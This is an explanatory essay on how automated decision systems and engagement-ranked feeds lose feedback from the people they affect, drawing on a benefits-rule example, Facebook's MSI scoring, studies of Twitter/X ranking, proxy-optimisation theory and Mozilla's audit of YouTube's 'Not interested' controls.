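# How deployed AI systems lose their feedback channel to the people they serve

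## What a feedback channel is and where it can break

Governments, insurers and internet companies use software to decide who gets a benefit, which treatments a health plan pays for and which posts people see first. Some of these programs learn from data, while others apply a fixed rule. All of them make mistakes, and the people they serve are often the first to feel the effects. These are all the people who use a system or are subject to its decisions, whether or not they chose it. A feedback channel is the whole route by which a person's experience of a system can lead to a change in that system. The route ends at the operator, the organisation that runs the system and can change it, alone or with its suppliers.

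In an invented example, a cook applies for housing benefit. Her employer pays her every four weeks, so about once a year two pay days fall in the same calendar month. The agency's software adds up that month's wages, gets twice her usual income and refuses the claim. The software follows a rule written by a programmer who forgot about four-weekly pay, and it uses no machine learning.

Seven things have to happen for that rule to be fixed. The cook has to notice that the refusal is wrong, which is hard because her income that month really was high. She has to trace the error to the system rather than blame the payroll office, a caseworker or herself. She has to complain. Somebody at the agency has to record the complaint in enough detail for a colleague to use, so a note like "caller unhappy with decision" is not enough. Somebody has to combine it with similar complaints, because one odd payslip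 can pass for an accident until it is grouped with others that have the same pay dates. The result has to reach a person with the authority to change the software. Finally, somebody has to check that the next cook gets her money and that the new rule has not started refusing someone else.

She can win an appeal, in which someone other than the first decision-maker reconsiders her case, while the software goes on refusing every other worker with the same pay dates. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) sets out an idealised challenge to an automated decision in six steps: a person discovers the harm, may ask for an explanation, considers whether to object, makes an argument, hears a justification in reply and gets a resolution. These steps are a good description of contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed. Diakopoulos allows that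 a successful challenge may lead to the system being redesigned or abandoned. But the six steps leave out the clerical work of recording complaints, combining them and passing them on, and a complaint can easily be lost during that work.

### A worked example

Suppose the agency's software makes 1,000 wrong decisions in a year. All the figures in the table are invented only to show how the steps interact.

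| Step | Share that gets through | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Software makes a wrong decision | | 1,000 |
| The person notices the harm | 60% | 600 |
| The person traces it to the system | 50% | 300 |
| The person complains | 20% | 60 |
| Staff make a usable record | 80% | 48 |
| Staff combine it with similar complaints, and it reaches someone able to act | 25% | 12 |
| Someone checks the change | no figure | |

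None of these rates is extremely low, but they multiply, so only 12 in 1,000 cases arrive.

Suppose the agency runs a publicity campaign that doubles the complaint rate to 40%. It receives 120 complaints and records 96 of them usably, and 24 reach someone able to act. If it instead leaves the complaint rate unchanged and passes on every complaint it has usably recorded, 48 reach someone able to act. The second reform gets twice as many complaints through and requires nothing more from claimants. But it can't get more than 48 through, because the other 952 wrong decisions never produced a usable record.

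The arithmetic assumes, probably wrongly, that the steps do not affect one another. If the office that forwards complaints has only enough staff to handle 12 a year, doubling the number of complaints will halve the share it forwards. People who see complaints answered may complain more. The number of cases is also a poor guide to how much the operator learns. A competent analyst could spot the problem from 12 cases that all involve four-weekly pay, but might attribute 12 cases with different causes to chance.

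### Complaints that nobody makes

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980), a well-known paper in the sociology of law, divides the steps that depend on the claimant into naming, blaming and claiming. Naming is recognising that an experience was harmful. Blaming is holding a person or organisation at fault and believing that something might be done. Claiming is asking whoever seems responsible for a remedy. The paper's example is a shipyard worker who has installed asbestos insulation for ten years and takes it for granted that he will have trouble breathing. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when such workers came to see their breathing as a problem.

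They wrote that most of the attrition happens in these early stages. People do not notice the injury, or they notice it and blame nobody, or they complain to family and friends but never to the organisation at fault. The invented figures follow the same pattern, with 940 of the 1,000 cases lost before anyone at the agency hears about them. Felstiner and his co-authors relied on research from the 1970s, so the pattern carries over to software better than any particular rate.

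They also worried that reform might widen the gap between social groups. Better access to courts and complaint offices helps people who already have a dispute, and class and education may decide who gets that far. In the worked example, suppose half of the 300 people who traced the error complain at a rate of 30% and the other half at 10%. The average is still 20%, and 12 cases still arrive, but nine come from the first group and three from the second. If the agency then passes on every recorded complaint, the figures become 36 and 12. Both groups gain, but the difference between them grows from six cases to 24, and an analyst who treats the complaints as representative of the errors will keep fixing the first group's problems.

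Harm that nobody noticed is hard to count, because asking people about their symptoms may change what they perceive. Felstiner and colleagues pointed out that some cases are easier, since a researcher can find house buyers with unfair loan contracts by reading the contracts. A benefits agency could likewise use the files it holds to recheck refusals without waiting for anyone to object.

People who are unhappy with an organisation may also just leave. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and speaking up "voice", and described how loyalty affects the choice between them. Lowenstein (2025) retells his example of declining public schools, in which affluent parents move their children to private schools. The parents who remain write letters and attend board meetings, but they have less influence because a public school does not depend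 on profit, and so responds less to pressure, and because the most influential parents have left.

The cook has no exit, because there is no other agency she can take her claim to. A social media user can exit, and if enough users do, the loss will hurt the company. But the company can see only that someone has closed an account, and will have to guess why.

### What operators measure instead

Because complaints are so scarce, operators tend to rely on numbers they can collect without them. A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the actual goal. A benefits office may count the claims it closes each day, although the law requires it to decide them correctly. Some social media feeds rank posts by engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, comments and viewing time.

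The problem with proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) cites his original version, in which a pattern found in past data tends to break down once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The paper describes the general failure as using a metric to improve a system until further optimisation is ineffective or harmful.

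Complaint counts can become less informative when an agency has a target for reducing them. Without a target, complaints and errors probably rise and fall together. If a minister then tells the agency to cut complaints, it can fix the software or move the complaint form four pages deeper into its website. If moving the form lowers the complaint rate from 20% to 10%, the agency meets its target, but the number of usable records falls from 48 to 24 and the software still makes 1,000 wrong decisions.

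A feedback channel is different from what machine learning researchers call a "feedback loop". *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines a feedback loop as existing when a system's decisions feed back into it as input. It distinguishes five types, according to whether the decision affects which people turn up, the people themselves, their measured features, their outcomes or the data used to retrain the model. Such a loop can run without anyone saying anything. For instance, a lender's model learns about repayment only from people who received loans.

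When the model wrongly refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it, her repayment never enters the data, so retraining cannot correct the mistake. She would have to tell the lender, and the lender would have to listen. People who stop using a system can also go missing from its data. Pagan and colleagues discuss voice assistants that work badly for non-native speakers. Those speakers stop using the product, later training data comes from native speakers, and the model may get worse for the people who left. The same paper finds that some feedback loops reduce bias, but they are no substitute for a channel through which people can report what they experienced.

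### Where complaints stop inside an organisation

A complaint that does arrive must still reach someone who can change the system. Organisational distance is the number of people between that person and whoever hears the complaint. Dan Davies, a former banking regulator, gives a good example in his book *The Unaccountability Machine*, quoted at length in 250bpm's *Accountability sinks*. An airline bumps a passenger from a flight, and the passenger complains to the gate attendant. The attendant can do nothing about it, and company policy does not let the passenger speak to someone who can. The passenger cannot fairly be angry with the attendant but has nobody else to talk to.

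Davies calls an arrangement like this an accountability sink. For a sink to work, "it has to break a link", he writes in a passage reproduced in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*. It must prevent the affected person's feedback from changing how the system operates. His fundamental law of accountability is that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. In *The Unaccountability Machine*, he remarks that "feedback" on consumer websites now means communication "of a kind which will probably be ignored".

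Sinks are not always bad, though. In an interview for Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), Davies recalled spending about a year on a book about how terrible they were before he realised that a modern economy cannot run on individuals who take every decision personally. In a courtroom, for example, people want the judge to follow a written rule and set aside personal prejudice. In Davies's view, the broken link from the bottom of the system to the people who make the decisions needs rebuilding more than accountability itself does.

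Accountability has a narrower meaning in the study of government. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information does not meet this definition, because nobody in particular has to examine it. Consulting the public does not meet it either, because consultation happens before the actor acts and involves no judgement of its conduct.

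An operator can have accountability without a working feedback channel, or a working feedback channel without accountability. The benefits agency may answer to parliament for every pound it spends while nobody acts on the cook's complaint. A small software company may fix a fault the day a customer reports it, without having to answer to any forum. The two ideas meet in what Bovens calls the learning perspective, which holds that accountability should confront officials with information about their own performance and give them a reason to improve.

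He also explains why a forum may struggle to find anyone to question. Rules pass through committees and many desks, and the people who made them often leave before anyone can see that the rules work badly. Conduct then results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". For example, the programmer who forgot about four-weekly pay may have changed jobs years ago.

### Not hearing, being unable to act, and overruling

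The cook can't tell why the agency didn't answer a complaint. Perhaps nobody with authority over the software heard of the problem, or the people who heard of it lacked the power to fix it, or someone who could have fixed it put another goal first.

A case from 250bpm shows how hard it can be for customers to tell whether a company doesn't know about a problem or has decided not to fix it. A credit company issued cards with room for 24 characters of the customer's name. Employees noticed that some applicants had longer names and told the business team. The team replied that such people were few and that the company would reject their applications rather than redesign the card. The applicants never learned the reason, so the company must have seemed to them unaware of the problem.

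The gate attendant is the clearest example of being unable to act. Even better staff mostly won't solve this by bending the rules, and Davies uses a grim case to explain why. In April 1999, a cargo of 440 ground squirrels arrived at Schiphol Airport near Amsterdam without import papers. A Dutch government department ordered them destroyed, and airport staff put them through an industrial shredder. The airline, KLM, later said its employees had made an "assessment mistake" in obeying. Davies thinks it unrealistic to expect people to follow orders 99 times and then rebel on the hundredth.

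Telling the three situations apart takes evidence from inside the operator: who received the complaint, what that person had the power to change, and what reasons anyone gave for leaving things alone. The remedies differ. If the operator has not heard the complaints, an easier complaint form helps. If staff hear them but cannot act, they need authority, money or a change in the law. If the operator has heard and decided not to change, more complaints may achieve nothing, and somebody has to change its goals or impose consequences. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple automation to raise welfare debts, continued after tribunals had ruled against its debts.

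The boundaries are not perfectly clear, because an operator that deliberately restricts complaints has, in a sense, already decided how to respond to them. Diakopoulos, citing research on dozens of real disputes over AI systems, lists restricting complaint channels among operators' responses to challenges, along with withholding information and delaying.

Overruling users is not always wrong. Claimants can ask for more than the law allows, and a change that helps one user may bother another. Whether an operator was entitled to prefer another goal depends on its principal, the person or body on whose behalf it is supposed to act. For a benefits agency, Bovens describes a chain in which voters delegate to parliament, parliament to ministers, and ministers to officials. The cook is one of those voters, at the far end of the chain from the officials. Administrative law protects her more directly.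 *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) summarises it as requiring agencies to act within the law, give reasons and submit to review.

A feed belongs to a company that answers to its shareholders, though how strictly is debatable. Davies told Salon that managers have real duties to a company's owners but, contrary to what business schools teach, no legal duty to maximise anything. Users are still not the company's principals, and Abiri notes that platforms exercise something close to public authority without public authorisation. A company that hears its users complain about the feed and doesn't change the ranking may be doing what its owners want.

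The agency has no such excuse. If it agrees that its software misapplies the benefit rules but keeps using it to save money, it is disobeying the body that made the rules. The cook can challenge this in court. The court is not the agency's principal either, but it can compel the agency to answer.

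## Feeds ranked by engagement on Facebook and X

Facebook's News Feed orders posts differently for each user, based on predictions of what that person will respond to. Late in 2017 the company saw that people were commenting, liking and resharing less. They were also writing fewer posts of their own, a decline that had gone on for years. Facebook didn't need complaints to discover this, because it records such behaviour automatically. But a data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams who studied the problem "never really figured out why metrics declined".

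### A score built in about a month

Facebook responded with a score called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced the change in January 2018 as a way to help people interact with friends and family, citing research that passive viewing was worse for their well-being. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Most of what outsiders know about MSI comes from internal documents, many of which Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed to US regulators and Congress in 2021. Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021), found in memos and training videos that Facebook was also motivated by fear that users who interacted less would eventually leave. The two motives are compatible. One employee said in a training video that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for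 them.

*Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz, 2021) describes a note from December 2017 in which Facebook staff asked how, in little more than a month, they could use "rigorous research and science" to weigh a like against a comment. Facebook surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found it meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who was responding than about the form of the response, and many put a low value on having a post reshared. Data scientists also used experiments, in which some posts received slightly more likes or comments than usual, to predict how many new posts the recipients would write. The weights therefore reflected partly what people said they valued and partly what kept them posting.

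Facebook's scoring formula for the first half of 2018 gave one point for a like, five for a reaction emoji or a reshare with no added text, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. A comment could count as significant if it had about five different words. Facebook then multiplied the total by a figure for how close the people involved were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

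Suppose a post in a hobby group gets 40 likes and ten one-sentence comments from fellow members. The likes earn 40 points and the comments 300, and halving the total leaves 170. The score is the same whether the comments are congratulations or insults. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society told Metz that the surveys seemed quite limited, because the document did not mention asking users about the content of posts or comments.

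### Warnings about the score

By the company's own measures, the change mostly worked. Comments fell more slowly, and the number of people using Facebook each day improved in most tests. According to one memo, users found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

During the summer of 2018 data scientists repeatedly surveyed Facebook users, and many said the quality of their feeds had dropped. That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the ranking rewarded divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed list making fun of white people, which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with one another about race. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first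 half of the year. But in November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

In April 2019 two more researchers reported complaints from European political parties, and similar ones from Taiwan and India. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Parties have a reason to blame an algorithm for their own attacks, but the Spanish parties said fairly frankly that they tried not to attack opponents and in the end used what worked.

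Facebook therefore heard about the problem from several sources, but their access to the company was very unequal. Peretti could write to a senior official, while most users could reach the data scientists only if they happened to receive a survey.

Facebook responded much faster to the drop in use than to the anger. In April 2018 staff found that the score was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September Facebook had identified 11 countries where it used a mix with more video. To address the anger, a data scientist proposed in April 2019 to limit "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. In the spring of 2020 Facebook removed a related boost for posts likely to be reshared in long chains, but only for civic and health information.

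Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other posts. In April 2020 she told colleagues that he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The company heard this feedback and overruled it, letting staff correct the score only if doing so did not materially lower it.

### The angry reaction

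Facebook's emoji reactions show how a user's objection to a post can count in its favour. Zuckerberg acknowledged that people can use reactions to express dislike, but the ranking formula gave a post five points for an angry face and one for a like, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of reporting by *The Washington Post*. When a user clicked "angry" to object to a post, Facebook recorded her objection, but its software used the click as a reason to show people more posts of that kind.

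One employee, playing devil's advocate, asked colleagues whether the fivefold weight would fill the feed with controversial posts. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook cut the angry face to 1.5 points, and in September 2020 an internal post announced that its weight would soon fall to zero. The choice was partly about public relations. According to Metz, a planning document from July 2020 records a discussion with communications staff about whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend to outsiders.

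After Facebook cut the weight to zero, data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. For this signal at least, Facebook could have had these benefits years earlier with no apparent loss of activity. The result does not prove that Stepanov's proposal would also have avoided reducing activity, because reshares and comments made up much more of the score.

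Another safeguard failed for posts with very high scores. When Facebook's software judged a post to be bad, the company could halve its score. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put them at the top of a feed.

Facebook disputed this account. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already taken likes, comments and shares into account, and that the company had run three tests before launch. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that Facebook had a team working to limit the harm. Andy Stone, a spokesman, wrote that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a good reply to the claim that a ranking formula divided the United States, but not to the narrower charge that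 staff knew the formula rewarded anger and that their chief executive resisted some of the fixes.

A 2021 commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defended the weights. It noted that every emoji reaction counted for five points and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so love had far more influence overall. That is true in total, but if the angry reactions were concentrated on a few posts, those posts still gained a lot, and the 2019 finding suggests that many of them were bad.

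### Why a fixed proxy goes wrong

Goodhart's law is a general warning about scores like this one. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which the harm is certain. In its model, a person cares about several things and always prefers more of each. The things compete for limited resources, so eventually one can grow only if another shrinks. The machine's only connection to what the person wants is a proxy that covers some of these things but not all, and it keeps raising that proxy as far as the limits allow.

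They prove that if this process settles down, everything missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the machine could reduce one of those things further and use the freed resources to increase the proxy. The result may be tolerable if those lowest levels are. Their main theorem shows when it won't be. For any level of well-being, however low, the machine will eventually push the person below it if at least one missing thing can fall far enough.

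The theorem requires that, for any chosen level of value, the possible states at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, this means that if the machine pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable. Under some technical conditions, this holds if each thing matters less to the person, relative to the resources it requires, as they get more of it.

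The same pattern appears in a simplified feed with 100 places. It has *a* posts that provoke comments and *b* posts that inform, and the rest is filler of no value to the reader. The feed's value to her is √*a* + √*b*, so the tenth informative post is worth more than the fiftieth. The operator's software is designed to increase *a*, regardless of *b*.

| Provoking posts (*a*), which the system maximises | Informative posts (*b*) | Value to the reader |
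|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 10.95 |
| 70 | 30 | 13.84 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.65 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 |

At first the software replaces filler with provoking posts, and the reader benefits. Once the filler is gone, each additional provoking post replaces an informative one. At (70, 30), one more provoking post is worth about 0.06 to her and the lost informative post about 0.09, so she starts losing immediately. The operator's number keeps rising from 70 to 100, with no sign of the point where her gains turned into losses. An early test would also have looked good, because the change did help her at first. In this example her value stops falling at 10, a little below where it started, because *b* cannot go below zero. The theorem's more alarming conclusion requires something that can fall much further, as a person's health might.

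Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found two solutions. The first is to forbid the software from changing anything outside the proxy. Here that would stop it at (70, 30), but in practice somebody would have to list and measure everything the proxy omits. The second is to update the proxy during use. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world and either switches the software off or gives it a new target. She bases the target on what she would now most like more of, relative to the resources it takes. At (70, 30) she would choose informative posts. The software would then move towards (50, 50), where the value peaks at 14.14, and she would stop it there.

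Updating is guaranteed to help only if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the software replaces five posts between the reader's checks, she can correct it at (75, 25), where the value is still 13.66. If it replaces 30, the informative posts are gone by the time she next looks.

In the model, the same person also experiences the loss and can change the target. At Facebook, these were different people. The company updated the proxy by changing its formula many times, and did so quickly when use fell in India. But users who disliked their feeds could not set a new target, and the people who could set one judged each proposal partly by its effect on the old target.

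### What Twitter users said they wanted

The Facebook documents record what employees observed and believed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied Twitter's ranking algorithm from outside the company by asking users about the posts it chose for them. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated both sets in random order.

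Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of people's choices about whom to follow. The researchers also asked participants, for every tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it, and called this their stated preference. The table gives the main results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings varied among the most recent tweets. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 is a large one.

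| Engagement ranking compared with most recent tweets | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

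Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the algorithm's picks, and felt a little happier but also angrier reading them. For political tweets, they preferred the most recent ones to the algorithm's picks. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking by engagement made people spend more time on the site.

Milli and colleagues built a third feed from each person's answers. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost all of the improvement came from showing people fewer tweets by their political opponents and less hostility towards their own side. Hostility towards their opponents stayed about the same. Giving people the tweets they ask for may therefore expose them to fewer opposing views without reducing the hostility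 they see towards the other side.

The researchers could reduce hostility without narrowing the feed by ranking the less hostile tweet higher when two were equally popular. This is a sensible compromise, though the preference for less hostile tweets comes from the designer as well as the user.

The small pool of tweets may also have caused the narrowing. The third feed was drawn from only about 20 tweets, roughly half of them selected by engagement ranking, so polite tweets from opponents may have been scarce. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a large national survey. A rating taken just after reading also does not show a lasting change of attitude. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking on users' hostility to the other party over up to three months. Those experiments could not measure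 changes in what people choose to publish, which is what the Polish and Spanish parties had complained about.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, April 2026), a small study, did not find the narrowing. The researchers gave young American adults one minute with a mock feed of eight posts and counted their interactions. They then showed the participants eight different posts of the same kinds and asked them to divide ten coins according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not interact with them more. One participant had once liked a conspiracy post and then received many similar posts they did not want.

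In the second half of the study, 20 participants arranged 15 posts for an invented user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. Their feeds resembled a feed ranked by total engagement less than random orderings did. The participants put trustworthy sources near the top and mixed political sides about as much as the engagement feed did. The difference from the Twitter result is not very surprising, because people may be more broad-minded when they choose for somebody else, and the researchers had deliberately selected posts with varied views. The study also does not measure how common the gap between wishes and behaviour is, since Kim and colleagues excluded the four people who did not show it.

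### Values and replies on X

When people are asked about individual tweets, it is unclear whether they are judging the topic, the author or the tone. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (August 2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked instead about people's general values. They used data from 715 American X users, whom they recruited in September and October 2024 to match the population on ethnicity, gender and party. Participants ranked 19 values from a standard psychological scale, including tradition, caring and personal security. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values expressed in posts.

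The researchers then compared rankings of the 19 values, where a correlation of 1 means that two lists have the same order and −1 that one reverses the other. Participants' own values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts by accounts they followed, so people had chosen accounts that suited them reasonably well. But participants' values correlated at −0.15 with the values that made a post from those accounts more likely to appear in the algorithmic "For You" feed. This second figure covers only posts from followed accounts and measures the direction in which the algorithm tilted the selection. It does not mean that the feed as a whole was the opposite of what users valued.

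To find a reason, Epstein and colleagues looked at what participants did in the 24 hours after joining.

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies did not, probably because people also reply to argue. Only 6.8% of interactions were replies, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At the maximum weight, if every other interaction counted as one like, the 68 replies in 1,000 interactions would count for 1,836 likes and everything else for 932. A Democrat who keeps arguing with posts she dislikes could therefore cause the algorithm to show her more of them.

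That explanation is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The data on individual behaviour cover 961 interactions by 149 people, so only about 65 would have been replies. The study was observational, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs an experimental test. A second, preregistered study found much the same pattern, except that the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* reports that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the figures for likes and reposts do not support such a general claim.

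The same team has made a browser extension that re-ranks a feed by the user's stated values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes such a method, in which users set priorities among values and the ranking model applies them. Users don't have to rate post after post because they are asked about their values in general. In an interview for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein warned that re-ranking by values might produce "value echo chambers", though he guessed that many people want a varied feed.

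The feed may also change the preferences that users state. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) summarises an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users. The experiment found that turning on the "For You" feed may shift political opinions in a conservative direction, and that the effect persisted after people went back to a chronological feed. If so, an operator that asks long-time users what they want is partly measuring the effects of its own ranking.

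### Whether behaviour is more truthful than a survey answer

An economist might reply that surveys prove little, because people say they want serious news and then read gossip. People give up time to read, whereas a survey answer commits them to nothing and may be what they think the researcher wants to hear. For such reasons, economists have usually trusted surveys less than revealed preferences, which are the wishes they infer from people's choices.

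*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how users' behaviour can mislead even an operator that wants only to make them happy. It compares the operator to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest would like more, while the guest is hoping that someone will move the bowl.

The model divides a user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the current post, and if the post appeals to it, the user automatically goes on to the next one. If not, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self benefits from each post until it has had enough, but every post takes time it could have spent elsewhere. It also decides whether to open the app, taking into account that the impulsive self may keep it there too long.

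If users had no impulsive self, a longer session would mean a happier user, but because they do, it may not. In the invented figures below, each post is worth 1.5 to the reflective self until it has had enough and nothing afterwards, and the time spent on every post subtracts 1.

| Version of the feed | Posts before she has had enough | Posts viewed on impulse afterwards | Session length | Net value to her |
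|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| More compelling | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Still more compelling | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

The second version removes three-quarters of the value the user originally got, while the third makes her better off. Both produce a 14-post session, so an operator who measures only session length would think them equally good. The last version would produce a 19-post session, but she never opens the app because she expects to be worse off if she does. The operator would see engagement rise from 11 posts to 14 and then fall to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues use this logic to explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

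The model does not show how often this happens. It also assumes an answer to part of the economist's objection by treating the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, though someone might sincerely think an evening of silly videos was well spent. Finally, it assumes users understand their own weaknesses better than most people do.

However, some experimental evidence supports giving people what they want on reflection. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, a 2023 study, compared recommendations based on people's actual preferences with recommendations based on their ideal preferences. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more. But they thought their time was less well spent, did not feel better off, and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. If they act on those answers, the feed that gets more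 clicks now will keep fewer customers over the long term.

### When engagement is a good guide

Engagement is most useful when people act deliberately and mean roughly what the operator thinks they mean. Reposting on X comes fairly close. Engagement also works well for material that people can easily put down, because they stop when they have had enough. It is least reliable where people act on impulse or in protest, as with angry-face reactions and arguments under political posts. Even a good measure needs more checking as the operator optimises it harder, because the reader can gain at first and lose later, as in the example with 100 places.

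The same response can also mean different things depending on who receives it. A reply to a friend is usually a conversation, while a reply to a politician may be a complaint. People had suggested as much in Facebook's 2017 surveys, saying that who responded mattered more to them than how. X changed its ranking to reflect this in the summer of 2026. After the study by Epstein and colleagues appeared, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that angry replies had been causing people to see more infuriating posts. He said the company had since given its prediction of replies a 15-fold boost when the post came from a friend, and that this had cut infuriating posts by an order of magnitude. 404 Media quotes his statement, which came without data. If the figure is right, X greatly improved its guess about what a reply means without asking the person who wrote it.

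## Buttons for refusing recommendations on YouTube and TikTok

YouTube and TikTok let users object to a recommendation by pressing a button marked "Not interested", which should require less guessing than X had to do with angry replies. Researchers call this an explicit signal, because the user presses the button to state a preference. Implicit signals are by-products of ordinary use, such as finishing a video or skipping it after a second, from which the software infers what the user likes.

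The button removes some of the obstacles that the cook faced with her benefit claim. The user has no form to fill in, and the software can record every press. But a press mainly affects that user's own recommendations, and how much depends on how the operator designed the ranking.

### Mozilla's experiment on YouTube

In 2022 Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a large test of YouTube's controls. Mozilla reported that many of the 2,757 people it had surveyed felt their actions had no effect on what YouTube recommended. One wrote, "Eventually it always comes back."

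In Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, 22,722 volunteers took part between December 2021 and June 2022. They installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. The extension randomly assigned each person to one of six groups. In four groups, the button sent YouTube a signal: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or an instruction to remove the video from the person's watch history. In the fifth group, the button sent nothing, as a placebo, and the sixth group did not see the button.

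Mozilla then paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube later recommended to the same person. It counted a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. Research assistants from the University of Exeter judged 44,434 of the roughly 163 million pairs, and a machine learning model trained on their judgements estimated the similarity of the rest. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the share of bad recommendations that each signal prevented, compared with the placebo. The figures cover pairs that the assistants had judged and that Mozilla considered high-risk.

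| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Most pairs were not high-risk. Over all pairs, the rate of bad recommendations in the placebo group was about 2.3%, according to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*. If the best signal also prevented 43% of those, the rate would fall to about 1.3%. A user who had rejected one video would then find 13 similar ones among her next 1,000 recommendations instead of 23. Despite this improvement, she might well decide that the button was broken, because she would see the 13 without knowing that it had prevented ten more.

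One volunteer rejected a video about what happened to the bones of a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week. Over the following months, YouTube kept recommending videos from the same series, about people who drank lava lamps or ate laxative brownies. It also recommended the cookie dough video again.

### YouTube's objection, and a second audit

YouTube said in a statement quoted by The Independent that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because filtering them out could create echo chambers. It added that Mozilla had not taken into account how YouTube's systems work.

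The point about topics is partly fair, because Mozilla counted a similar video from another channel as a failure even for "Don't recommend channel", which refers to only one channel. Mozilla conceded that one press perhaps should not suppress a subject permanently, and that people's later viewing might have justified some of the recommendations. Tubefilter (2022) noted that people who install such an extension may not be typical users, and that Mozilla's browser, Firefox, competes with Google's Chrome.

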